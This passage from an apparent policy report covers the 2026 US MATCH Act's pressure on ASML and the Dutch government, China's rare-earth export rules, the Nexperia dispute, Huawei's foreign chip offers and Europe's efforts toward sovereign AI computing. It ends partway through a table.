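An ally that missed the deadline could adopt the controls later, and American officials could then lift the American controls but would not have to. If they did, and later decided that the ally had weakened its rules, they would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days of that decision. If the Netherlands adopted the controls, it would therefore lose much of its freedom to relax them later. The House version would expire after five years.

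The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is somewhat milder. It describes an agreement reached with "positive incentives" as the best path but provides no money for them. Officials would judge each ally separately. Before acting against one, they would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine American security. An administration could spare an ally by declining to certify this.

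An amendment made since April removed the MATCH Act's blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes in very cold wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. By August the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a campaign by conservative groups to keep it in the final version. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the sponsors the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

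Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, then said that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. But the negotiated defence bill includes it and two other chip bills, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Negotiators kept the pressure on allies to stop maintaining Chinese factories' tools, according to Techkoll, which cites the South China Morning Post, but Congress had yet to pass the defence bill.

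### What ASML could lose

ASML had revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025, and 33 percent of it, about €10.8 billion, came from China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts the Chinese share at a fifth, so ASML may already have become less dependent on China.

Estimates of the possible loss differ widely:

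- **Servicing alone:** $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year is the usual figure, or roughly 3 to 4 percent of revenue.
- **The investment research firm Morningstar:** €5 billion to €7 billion of sales in China.
- **The highest estimate:** up to $9 billion, or about a quarter of revenue.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. On 2025 figures, the lost revenue would be nearly €5 billion, several times the usual estimate of servicing revenue. Dassen may have assumed that Chinese customers who could not get repairs would also stop buying machines.

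ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports that Morningstar expects ASML to be able to redirect most of the Chinese demand. This is plausible for new machines, because chips are in short supply and manufacturers outside China are expanding. But ASML could not use sales elsewhere to replace the maintenance fees it earns on machines already in China.

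The bill would hurt China soonest by cutting off servicing. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a while to affect them. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer working chips per wafer within 12 to 18 months. But critics of the bill think Chinese engineers would take the machines apart, modify them and learn to copy them.

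### The Dutch and Japanese responses and the sponsors' case

The Dutch government has objected to the bill for months. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as irritated after talks in Washington in June. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson said countries should set their own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

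On 26 November, nearly all parties present in the Dutch parliament supported a motion asking Congress not to pass the MATCH Act in its current form. Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reports that the motion accepted American security concerns about sensitive chip technology and described Dutch export policy as already very strict. The parliament's foreign trade committee then took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress. The committee warned that the legislation replaces partnership with coercion, as Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported on 3 December. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the committee also argued that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect.

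The next day, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a second letter, from the cabinet. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given the existing agreements (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, also said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on 9 December in a last attempt to stop the bill.

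Japan has at least as much business at stake as the Netherlands, since the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Yet its government does not appear to have campaigned publicly against the bill as the Dutch government has. One reason may be that Japan relies on American forces for its defence against China. Japan can also tighten its controls by adding items to a list that names no country, which attracts less attention than a dispute over an American law.

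The MATCH Act's sponsors answer that allied companies profit from gaps in the controls. American toolmakers already have to refuse some work in advanced Chinese factories that foreign competitors are allowed to accept. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors say the bill would let American firms compete on equal terms.

The bill's supporters also reject Dassen's argument that restrictions push China to develop its own tools faster. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China and a sponsor of the bill, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would build its own industry anyway and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market". FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls DUV lithography the "most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain.

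Moolenaar is probably right about Beijing's intentions, since China has pursued self-reliance for years, but a servicing ban could speed up that effort. It would give Chinese factories a much stronger reason to accept a mediocre Chinese machine, and toolmakers improve their products by seeing how they perform in real factories. If China needs until the 2030s to make good lithography machines, as Epoch AI expects, China could lose several years of chip production under the ban. But if Chinese engineers learn to maintain the machines they have, ASML would lose its business in China and the United States would gain much less.

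### South Korea's plants and memory exports

South Korean companies own factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes ordinary memory (DRAM) in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. The October 2022 controls would have kept American tools out of these plants, but BIS gave both companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it replaced the exemption with indefinite permission, under a status called "validated end user".

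On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status at the end of the year. It argued that foreign companies should not have a privilege in China that American-owned factories lacked. Samsung and SK Hynix would have to apply for licences, and BIS intended to grant licences to keep the plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. BIS expected about 1,000 extra applications a year.

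In December 2025 Reuters reported that the United States had given the two companies annual approvals for 2026, which spared them most of the separate applications. TSMC, which lost a similar permission for its factory in Nanjing, also received an annual licence. But chip factories have to be planned more than a year ahead. A memory plant that cannot upgrade falls behind within a few years, and its owner now has to ask Washington each year for permission to keep it supplied.

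The House version of the MATCH Act exempts existing foreign-owned plants from the countrywide controls as long as they stay foreign-owned. If SK Hynix sold its Wuxi plant to a Chinese company, the plant would lose the exemption, which makes it worth less to the buyer. The bill separately covers factories whose owner has a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. Read literally, that provision could bring an otherwise exempt Samsung factory under the restrictions if Samsung had such an agreement.

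The United States also limits what South Korean companies can sell to China from their factories at home. Its licence requirement for HBM covers stacks made in South Korea because their production depends on American technology. The requirement applies to stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. When BIS introduced the rule in December 2024, it said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation in Nvidia's H100, carries 819 gigabytes a second on about 110 square millimetres, or roughly 7.4 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

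Samsung had more to lose from the HBM rule than SK Hynix, which sold most of its output to Nvidia. Reuters reported in August 2024 that China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. Demand from American chip designers has since grown so much that the lost Chinese sales matter less. Korean memory makers may gain from tighter tool controls, because CXMT would find it harder to expand and to make HBM.

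### Taiwan's controls and TSMC's customers

China claims Taiwan as its territory, so the Taiwanese government has its own reasons to deny technology to Chinese companies. It requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. It also reviews large investments abroad by Taiwanese chipmakers. In late 2025 a Taiwanese official said TSMC's foreign plants would have to stay two generations behind the most advanced process it uses in Taiwan.

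TSMC's checks on customers failed in one important case. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC, which was not supposed to supply Huawei. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Washington think tank CSIS later reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million such dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so that would be enough for a million chips.

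TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese authorities. BIS then ordered TSMC to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Under the January 2025 rule for contract chipmakers, TSMC must also fill in a form identifying some of its customers and report their orders to BIS. It could face heavy penalties if it overlooks a front company.

The United States also wants TSMC to make more chips in America. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025. In January 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible the following month.

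More production in Arizona would protect American companies if a war or blockade closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Many Taiwanese worry that it would also weaken their "silicon shield", the added reason other countries have to defend Taiwan while they depend on its chips.

### Tariffs and the deals they produced

Washington can use tariffs to press companies to build chip factories in the United States. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to threaten national security. The department began an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025, and in August Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on chips, with an exemption for companies building in the United States. This extends the national security argument to allies, since the supposed threat comes from buying their chips.

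The tariff that Trump announced on 14 January 2026 was much narrower. It is 25 percent and covers chips in two ranges:

| Total processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt. The tariff therefore mainly affects chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Trump left open a wider tariff on semiconductors, and that possibility mattered more to America's allies, which had been negotiating terms in advance:

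| | Investment promised in the United States | Terms on semiconductor tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $250 billion by companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees | Duty-free quotas for companies that build American factories |
| South Korea | $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding | No worse than a later deal covering at least as much chip trade |
| Japan | $550 billion | No higher than the lowest rate given to any other country |

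The Taiwanese quota depends on how much capacity a company builds in the United States. While its American factory is under construction, a company may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the duty. Once the factory is complete, the company may import 1.5 times the new capacity. A company that builds a factory for 100,000 wafers a year could first import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers duty-free, and later 150,000 on top of the 100,000 it makes in the United States. The total is 250,000 in both cases, so a company has to build more capacity to sell more there without paying duty.

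South Korea's clause was clearly written with Taiwan in mind, since few other countries sell as many chips. It ensures that Taiwan cannot get better terms than South Korea, but Korean companies may have to build on a similar scale to Taiwanese companies to benefit.

These governments made large promises to avoid a tariff that the United States had not yet imposed. The promises are so large that they are hard to enforce and perhaps unlikely to be kept in full. Even so, an ally that gives up sales to China for the sake of American security can reasonably wonder why the United States treats its chips as a threat.

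### Who pays for alignment

The main toolmakers all depend heavily on China, according to their annual results:

| Company | Annual revenue | Share from China | Sales in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands), 2025 | €32.7 billion | 33% | €10.8 billion |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan), year to March 2025 | ¥2.4 trillion | about 40% | about ¥1 trillion |
| Applied Materials (US), year to October 2025 | $28.4 billion | about 30% | about $8.5 billion |
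| Lam Research (US), year to June 2025 | $18.4 billion | about 34% | about $6.3 billion |

American companies would share the cost of stricter controls, and the MATCH Act would tighten the rules for them too. But the Netherlands has less to gain from the controls, and its economy depends more on the industry. ASML's sales in China equal nearly 1 percent of Dutch economic output, while those of Applied Materials and Lam together equal about 0.05 percent of American output. The United States also has Nvidia and the leading AI developers, which benefit from keeping Chinese rivals short of chips. The Netherlands has no comparable industry to protect.

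The harm could be greater if China retaliates. IO+ notes that China adopted decrees in 2026 that let it punish foreign companies for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might then have to choose which government's law to break.

Dutch critics also point out that Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, while Congress wants ASML to stop repairing older machines. The AI Overwatch Act in the defence bill would partly address this complaint by banning sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, but the H200 is one generation older.

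### Pressure and later cooperation

American pressure has worked before. The Dutch government blocked the EUV sale in 2019, joined the tool controls in 2023 and took over licensing of the two older models a year after BIS claimed authority over them. ASML cannot quickly replace its American parts, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan wants to lose American protection. Both governments would probably adopt much of what Congress wants rather than let BIS regulate their companies directly.

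Those earlier steps also left allies some discretion. The Dutch government could write its own export control list, decide each licence application and tell its parliament that the policy was Dutch. The MATCH Act would remove most of that discretion, because an ally would have to adopt and maintain controls with the same practical effect as American ones. Even a government that complied would have reason to fund alternatives to American components and to be slower to agree to future American requests.

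Even after imposing restrictions on chipmaking tools, Washington would need allied officials to help enforce them. Dutch customs and licensing staff know which machines ASML has shipped and which Chinese factories have them. If the Dutch government regards a ban on servicing those machines as its own policy, it can investigate engineers who give advice remotely or companies that send spare parts through a third country. If the ban rests only on American law, Dutch officials have no duty to enforce it, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security has few staff abroad who could.

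## Chinese pressure on third countries and Chinese offers of computing power

The countries that Washington asks to give up sales to China also buy Chinese minerals, and many of their companies have factories in China, so Beijing can put pressure on them too. China has written export rules under which it claims authority over foreign companies, much as the United States does. It also offers other governments chips and AI models, although it has few chips to spare.

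### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued six notices on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials, which the law firm CMS summarises in *China tightens export controls on rare earths*. One required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before shipping certain goods between countries outside China. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes this requirement as a first for China.

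That notice, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), covers certain strong magnets, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, the pieces of material from which chip factories deposit thin films onto wafers. It also covers the metals and alloys used to make them. A company outside mainland China would need a permit to export such an item to any place other than China in three cases:

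- The company made a magnet, part or target abroad, and listed Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1 percent of its value.
- The company made the item abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets.
- The item itself came from China.

Suppose a Japanese company makes a precision motor with dysprosium magnets and sells it for €5,000 to a Dutch maker of lithography machines. If the magnets contain €5 worth of Chinese dysprosium, the company would need Beijing's permission to send the motor from Japan to the Netherlands.

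MOFCOM would then consider the buyer and the purpose. "In principle" it would refuse foreign military users, companies on its control lists and subsidiaries in which those companies hold at least 50 percent. It would decide case by case on items used to make logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the tools and materials for producing either. The Japanese motor would fall under this review because the Dutch machine prints such chips.

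The same review would apply to items for research on AI with potential military uses. Almost any capable AI model has such uses, and all leading AI chips are made with processes well below 14 nanometres. The wording would therefore let Chinese officials delay supplies to most of the AI chip industry outside China without formally banning exports.

The 0.1 percent threshold would have affected parts more than whole machines. A €100 million lithography machine would need to contain €100,000 worth of the listed Chinese rare earths to reach the threshold, which is unlikely. Spare motors and magnets would reach it easily, so toolmakers would have had the most trouble with components and repairs.

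### Suspended rules and those still in force

The rule on foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, but in November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended it for a year. On 9 November 2026 MOFCOM extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, now lists 11 January as the start date.

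Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each shipment of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, since April 2025. China never suspended this older requirement, and Notice 61 is based on the same seven elements. MOFCOM can therefore still decide whether a Japanese magnet maker gets its dysprosium, although it has given up, for now, the power to decide where the magnets go afterwards.

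China controls gallium and germanium exports on a separate timetable. It has required licences to export them to any country since August 2023, and in December 2024 it generally banned sales to the United States. It also threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passed Chinese supplies of either metal on to American buyers.

Beijing suspended the general ban in November 2025. On 24 November 2026, MOFCOM extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, despite the new American rule on remote access. The state media report *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) adds that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

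Short extensions let Beijing maintain the threat without facing the consequences of carrying it out. But they also encourage buyers to look for other suppliers, because companies can't plan a magnet factory around a promise that lasts only two months.

China has also singled out Japan, a treaty ally of the United States. In February 2026 MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use their purchases. It added others to its export control list and presented the measures as a response to Japan's "remilitarization".

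### Nexperia

The Dutch company Nexperia makes diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents each. They have little to do with AI, but cars contain hundreds of them. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020, so the American affiliates rule of September 2025 covered Nexperia.

A day after that rule took effect, the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that allowed a minister to block the company's decisions. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that the government cited poor governance and risks to European supply. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, who controls Wingtech, as a director of Nexperia and placed nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration.

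Dutch court records showed that American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang, then its chief executive, to be exempt from the American restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. It had its own worries about Zhang moving technology and production out of Europe, but the American rule made the matter more urgent.

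China retaliated on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from exporting. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe, but about 70 percent of its shipments came from an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

Within about four weeks, Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada. The parts maker Bosch cut working hours at a German plant. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to test a replacement before they can use it.

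China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, after Trump and Xi met. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The Dutch order had started the dispute, but the United States and China did much to settle its most urgent part.

The court's measures stayed in place, and the company has since split in practice. Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in October 2025, and its Chinese arm found other suppliers. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of building a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). A Dutch court has also granted an injunction to protect Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

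Wingtech has sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment business.

Dutch and Chinese courts now give conflicting orders. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines could reach €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no effect in China, and that anyone who helps violate the Chinese court's orders may be liable under Chinese law (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). A company that works with Nexperia could therefore follow Dutch law and still face a lawsuit in Dongguan.

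The officials appointed by the Dutch court are now looking for investors and adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Wingtech says the officials proposed letting it keep the Chinese businesses while outside investors took control of the rest. The officials deny that they are preparing to divide Nexperia. They say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries.

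A division along those lines would have one clear advantage, because the American affiliates rule would no longer cover Nexperia on Wingtech's account if Wingtech's share fell below 50 percent. This matters because the suspension of that rule also ends on 10 January.

### Huawei chips abroad

Huawei has promoted its Ascend chips in several regions but does not appear to have completed a confirmed foreign sale:

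| Market | Offer or plan | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia | About 2,000 chips, offered in 2025 | No known sale |
| Egypt | 2,008 chips for one training cluster and two for running models | Egypt has announced a large data centre with Nvidia technology |
| Malaysia | Ascend 910C chips, number unknown | Government preparing separate Chinese and American systems |
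| South Korea | First launch of Ascend chips in the country | Expected in the fourth quarter, no known sale |
| Latin America | Ascend chips in the region | Huawei was considering it in June |

Huawei's bid to build AI data centres in Egypt is the best documented of these offers. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei offered 1,408 of its newest chips for training and 600 newer or older ones for running models, with a 12-month construction period. The US State Department then tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

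Even if all 2,008 chips were Ascend 950s, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000 each, they would total about 16 million TPP. That equals roughly 300 Nvidia B300s, or a thousandth of what Qatar would have if it bought 300,000 B300s under its agreement with Washington.

*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that soon after Xi visited Cairo in September 2026, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre based on Nvidia technology. Two hundred megawatts could run tens of thousands of GPUs, which would probably cost more than $1 billion, so the figure may cover only part of the project. Egypt has not said that it rejected Huawei's bid, and it could still accept that bid as well as the Nvidia-based project.

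Malaysia came closer to choosing Huawei. In September 2026 it was considering the Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project, according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle. The project is meant to give the country more control over its data. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) points out that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before.

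The United States pressed Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim for a role in the AI project, and Malaysia is now preparing one system with American technology and another with Chinese (The Star's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026)). Having both reduces Malaysia's dependence on either country, but it must pay for two sets of equipment and adapt software to each.

The South Korean plan is notable because South Korea is an American treaty ally. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reported it in July. The Latin American plan is more tentative. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports it from an interview with the head of Huawei's cloud business there.

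Chinese companies have a larger presence in older kinds of computing. Huawei sells cloud services from data centres in Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and Lee counts dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018. Many concern surveillance or city management. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture by SenseTime, a facial recognition company. Chinese suppliers gain customers and local staff from these contracts, but the contracts provide little computing power for advanced AI.

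### How far scarcity limits the offer

Supply is the main limit on what Huawei can offer. Stan reports that in 2025 Huawei offered foreign buyers only its second-best chip, because it made too few of its best, the 910C. By 2026 it could include the newer Ascend 950 in a foreign bid. But production of that chip was still limited in September, and Huawei was restricting foreign sales to serve customers at home. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026)).

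Huawei therefore cannot replace American suppliers in a country that wants a campus on the scale of Abu Dhabi's. It could probably supply enough chips for a ministry, a university or a national language model, which need far fewer. Malaysia's whole project would cost less than 2 percent of the data centre and cloud investment the country attracted in the first nine months of 2026.

A small Chinese offer can also improve a country's bargaining position with the United States. The United States sought a role in both Egypt and Malaysia after it learned of Huawei's plans. American officials might have made some offer anyway, but Huawei's interest gave them a reason to hurry. A country has this advantage only while American officials believe Huawei could deliver.

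### Open-weight models and China's global AI plans

China can share AI models much more easily than chips. Anyone may download and run the learned parameters of an open-weight model. A government that runs such a model does not need continuing service from an American company such as OpenAI, and the developer cannot withdraw the downloaded copy.

Some of these models are small enough to run on a modest budget. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so one server can hold the model and serve a limited number of users. A country's public services would need many more servers.

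The example also shows the limits of this independence, since the server contains American chips. Huawei's hardware is becoming an alternative. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a state media article, reports that a common open-source program for running models now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several of Huawei's Ascend systems. But users still depend on Chinese developers for new versions of the models, which those developers could stop publishing.

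The Chinese government also includes computing power in its diplomacy. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for more data centres and computing infrastructure, common technical standards and help for developing countries, but it does not promise any country a specific number of chips. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing presents AI both as a global public good and as a weapon in international competition. Training courses and shared standards fit both aims and use few scarce chips, so China can offer them widely.

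### The American warning about Ascend chips

A country that wants Huawei's chips also has to consider American law. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, issued on 13 May 2025, warned companies everywhere that using certain Chinese AI chips could violate US export controls.

General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, finance or service an item subject to American export law if they know that a violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) quotes the full list of forbidden activities, which even includes storing and transporting the item. BIS applies the prohibition to Ascend chips in three steps:

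1. American law covers the chips under the foreign direct product rule.
2. Huawei is on the Entity List, so its suppliers needed licences that they probably did not have.
3. Anyone who uses the chips and knows this, or has reason to know it, may be committing a further violation.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D only as examples. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, it also covers other chips above the American control threshold if the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The newer Ascend 950 exceeds the threshold of 4,800 TPP, so the guidance would still apply to a buyer who switched to it from the 910C.

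Buyers would also struggle to claim ignorance. Lichtenbaum (2025) points out in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that the guidance notified companies inside and outside the United States that the chips were probably illegal. Freshfields, another law firm, adds that the prohibition covers indirect involvement in a transaction, which could worry a bank or maintenance company.

But the guidance is not a court ruling, and its presumption can be wrong about a particular chip. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American controls, then changed this to a warning about the risks of using them. MOFCOM responded that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might violate Chinese law. A data centre operator that cancelled an Ascend order because of the guidance could therefore face a claim in China.

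A third country can still choose Huawei under its own laws, and Washington has not publicly punished a foreign government for doing so. The companies involved bear most of the risk. An operator that also needs Nvidia chips, American software or dollar loans has more to lose than a state-owned operator with no American suppliers. Malaysia's two systems could reduce the risk if separate companies run them, but the guidance does not guarantee any protection for such an arrangement.

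The guidance does not apply to Chinese open-weight models. A government can run DeepSeek on Nvidia chips without using any of the hardware that BIS warned about. This is probably the easiest way for most countries to use Chinese AI, although they still depend on the United States for chips.

### American and Chinese claims over foreign companies

Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes Notice 61 as containing Chinese versions of the main American rules on foreign-made goods. The two systems are similar on paper but differ in their reach and enforcement:

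| | United States, AI chips and related products | China, Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act and Export Administration Regulations | Export Control Law and regulations on dual-use items |
| Threshold for foreign-made goods | Usually 25 percent American content by value, but none under the foreign direct product rule | 0.1 percent Chinese rare-earth content by value, but none for goods made with Chinese technology |
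| When a foreign seller needs permission | Depends on the chip, destination, owner and use | Any export of a covered item to a place outside China |
| Ownership rules | Headquarters test in force; 50 percent rule suspended | 50 percent rule suspended |
| Discretion | Published review policies, with many case-by-case decisions | Refusals "in principle", with case-by-case review for advanced chips and military AI |
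| Enforcement | Fines, blacklisting and loss of American technology | Likely loss of Chinese supplies and action against business in China |

Both legal claims rest on national security, and neither requires the consent of the country where the foreign company operates. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* notes that Notice 61 was the first practical use of Article 49 of China's regulations on dual-use items (goods with civilian and military uses). China now has the legal means to write similar rules for other materials.

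The Chinese threshold of 0.1 percent is far below the US threshold of 25 percent, but this doesn't show that China's rules are stricter for AI chips, because the US foreign direct product rule has no minimum share of value.

China's permit requirement would also cover shipments to more countries. A German company can receive Nvidia chips for ordinary use without an American licence, but a Japanese company would need a Chinese permit to send that German company a covered magnet. In that respect Notice 61 is closer to the AI Diffusion Rule than to the American controls now in force, although, unlike that rule, it exempts no friendly countries.

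Officials in both countries have wide discretion. Foreign companies can consult decades of American practice, but no comparable record exists for Notice 61 because its main provisions have never taken effect. Companies would also have to submit applications in which the Chinese version is definitive, and they might have to reveal sensitive information about their customers to a government that supports their competitors.

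American and Chinese controls differ most in enforcement. BIS has investigated foreign companies for decades, and even TSMC gave up Huawei's business to comply with its rules. China would find it difficult to trace a few euros' worth of dysprosium through several foreign factories, so it would depend heavily on the declarations that companies pass to their customers. China's threat could still work quickly, because a factory without magnets or simple transistors may have to close within weeks, whereas a data centre can keep using the chips it has when new deliveries stop.

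## How allied states try to secure their own computing power

"Sovereign compute" is computing power that a state can use without another state's permission. No allied state has it in full. Even a data centre that needs no new chips depends on its operator, that operator's government and the developers of its AI models. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. A project can remove one dependence but not the others, so it helps to look at each separately.

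### Layers of dependence

JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, opened in September 2025 at Jülich in western Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, whose processors are as fast as an H100. It cost about €500 million, including six years of operation.

| Layer | In JUPITER's case | European control |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Jülich, Germany | Full |
| Owner and operator | EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states, owns it; a German public research centre runs it | Full |
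| Law that binds the operator | German and EU law, but American export law also covers the chips | Partial |
| Design and manufacture of the chips | Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan | Almost none |
| Models | Whatever the users install | Full for European models, good for downloaded foreign ones, none for closed American ones |

Public ownership gives Germany more control over a computer than having it on German soil alone would. If Microsoft ran the same machine in the same building, the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, could require it to give customers' data to American investigators. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told French senators that he could not guarantee this would never happen without French approval. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes the general point that judging sovereignty by where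 data are stored can overstate a country's control.

Governments outside the United States can also disrupt an operator's service to customers abroad. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, to comply with EU sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

JUPITER is vulnerable because it relies on American chips. Washington could stop American companies from supplying spare parts and software updates, and it could refuse a licence for the machine's successor, though it could not easily switch the chips off. American law already limits the operator, Jülich, which would need a licence under the November 2026 rule to rent more than about 760 of the chips, or 3 percent of the machine, to a Chinese company.

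EuroHPC has tried to reduce this dependence a little. A smaller part of JUPITER is due to use Rhea1, a general-purpose processor designed by the French company SiPearl. But TSMC makes Rhea1 too, and Rhea1 cannot replace the Nvidia chips for AI.

### The main programmes

The figures below mix money that governments have spent with money they only hope to raise, and installed chips with announced ones.

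| | Public money | AI chips | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
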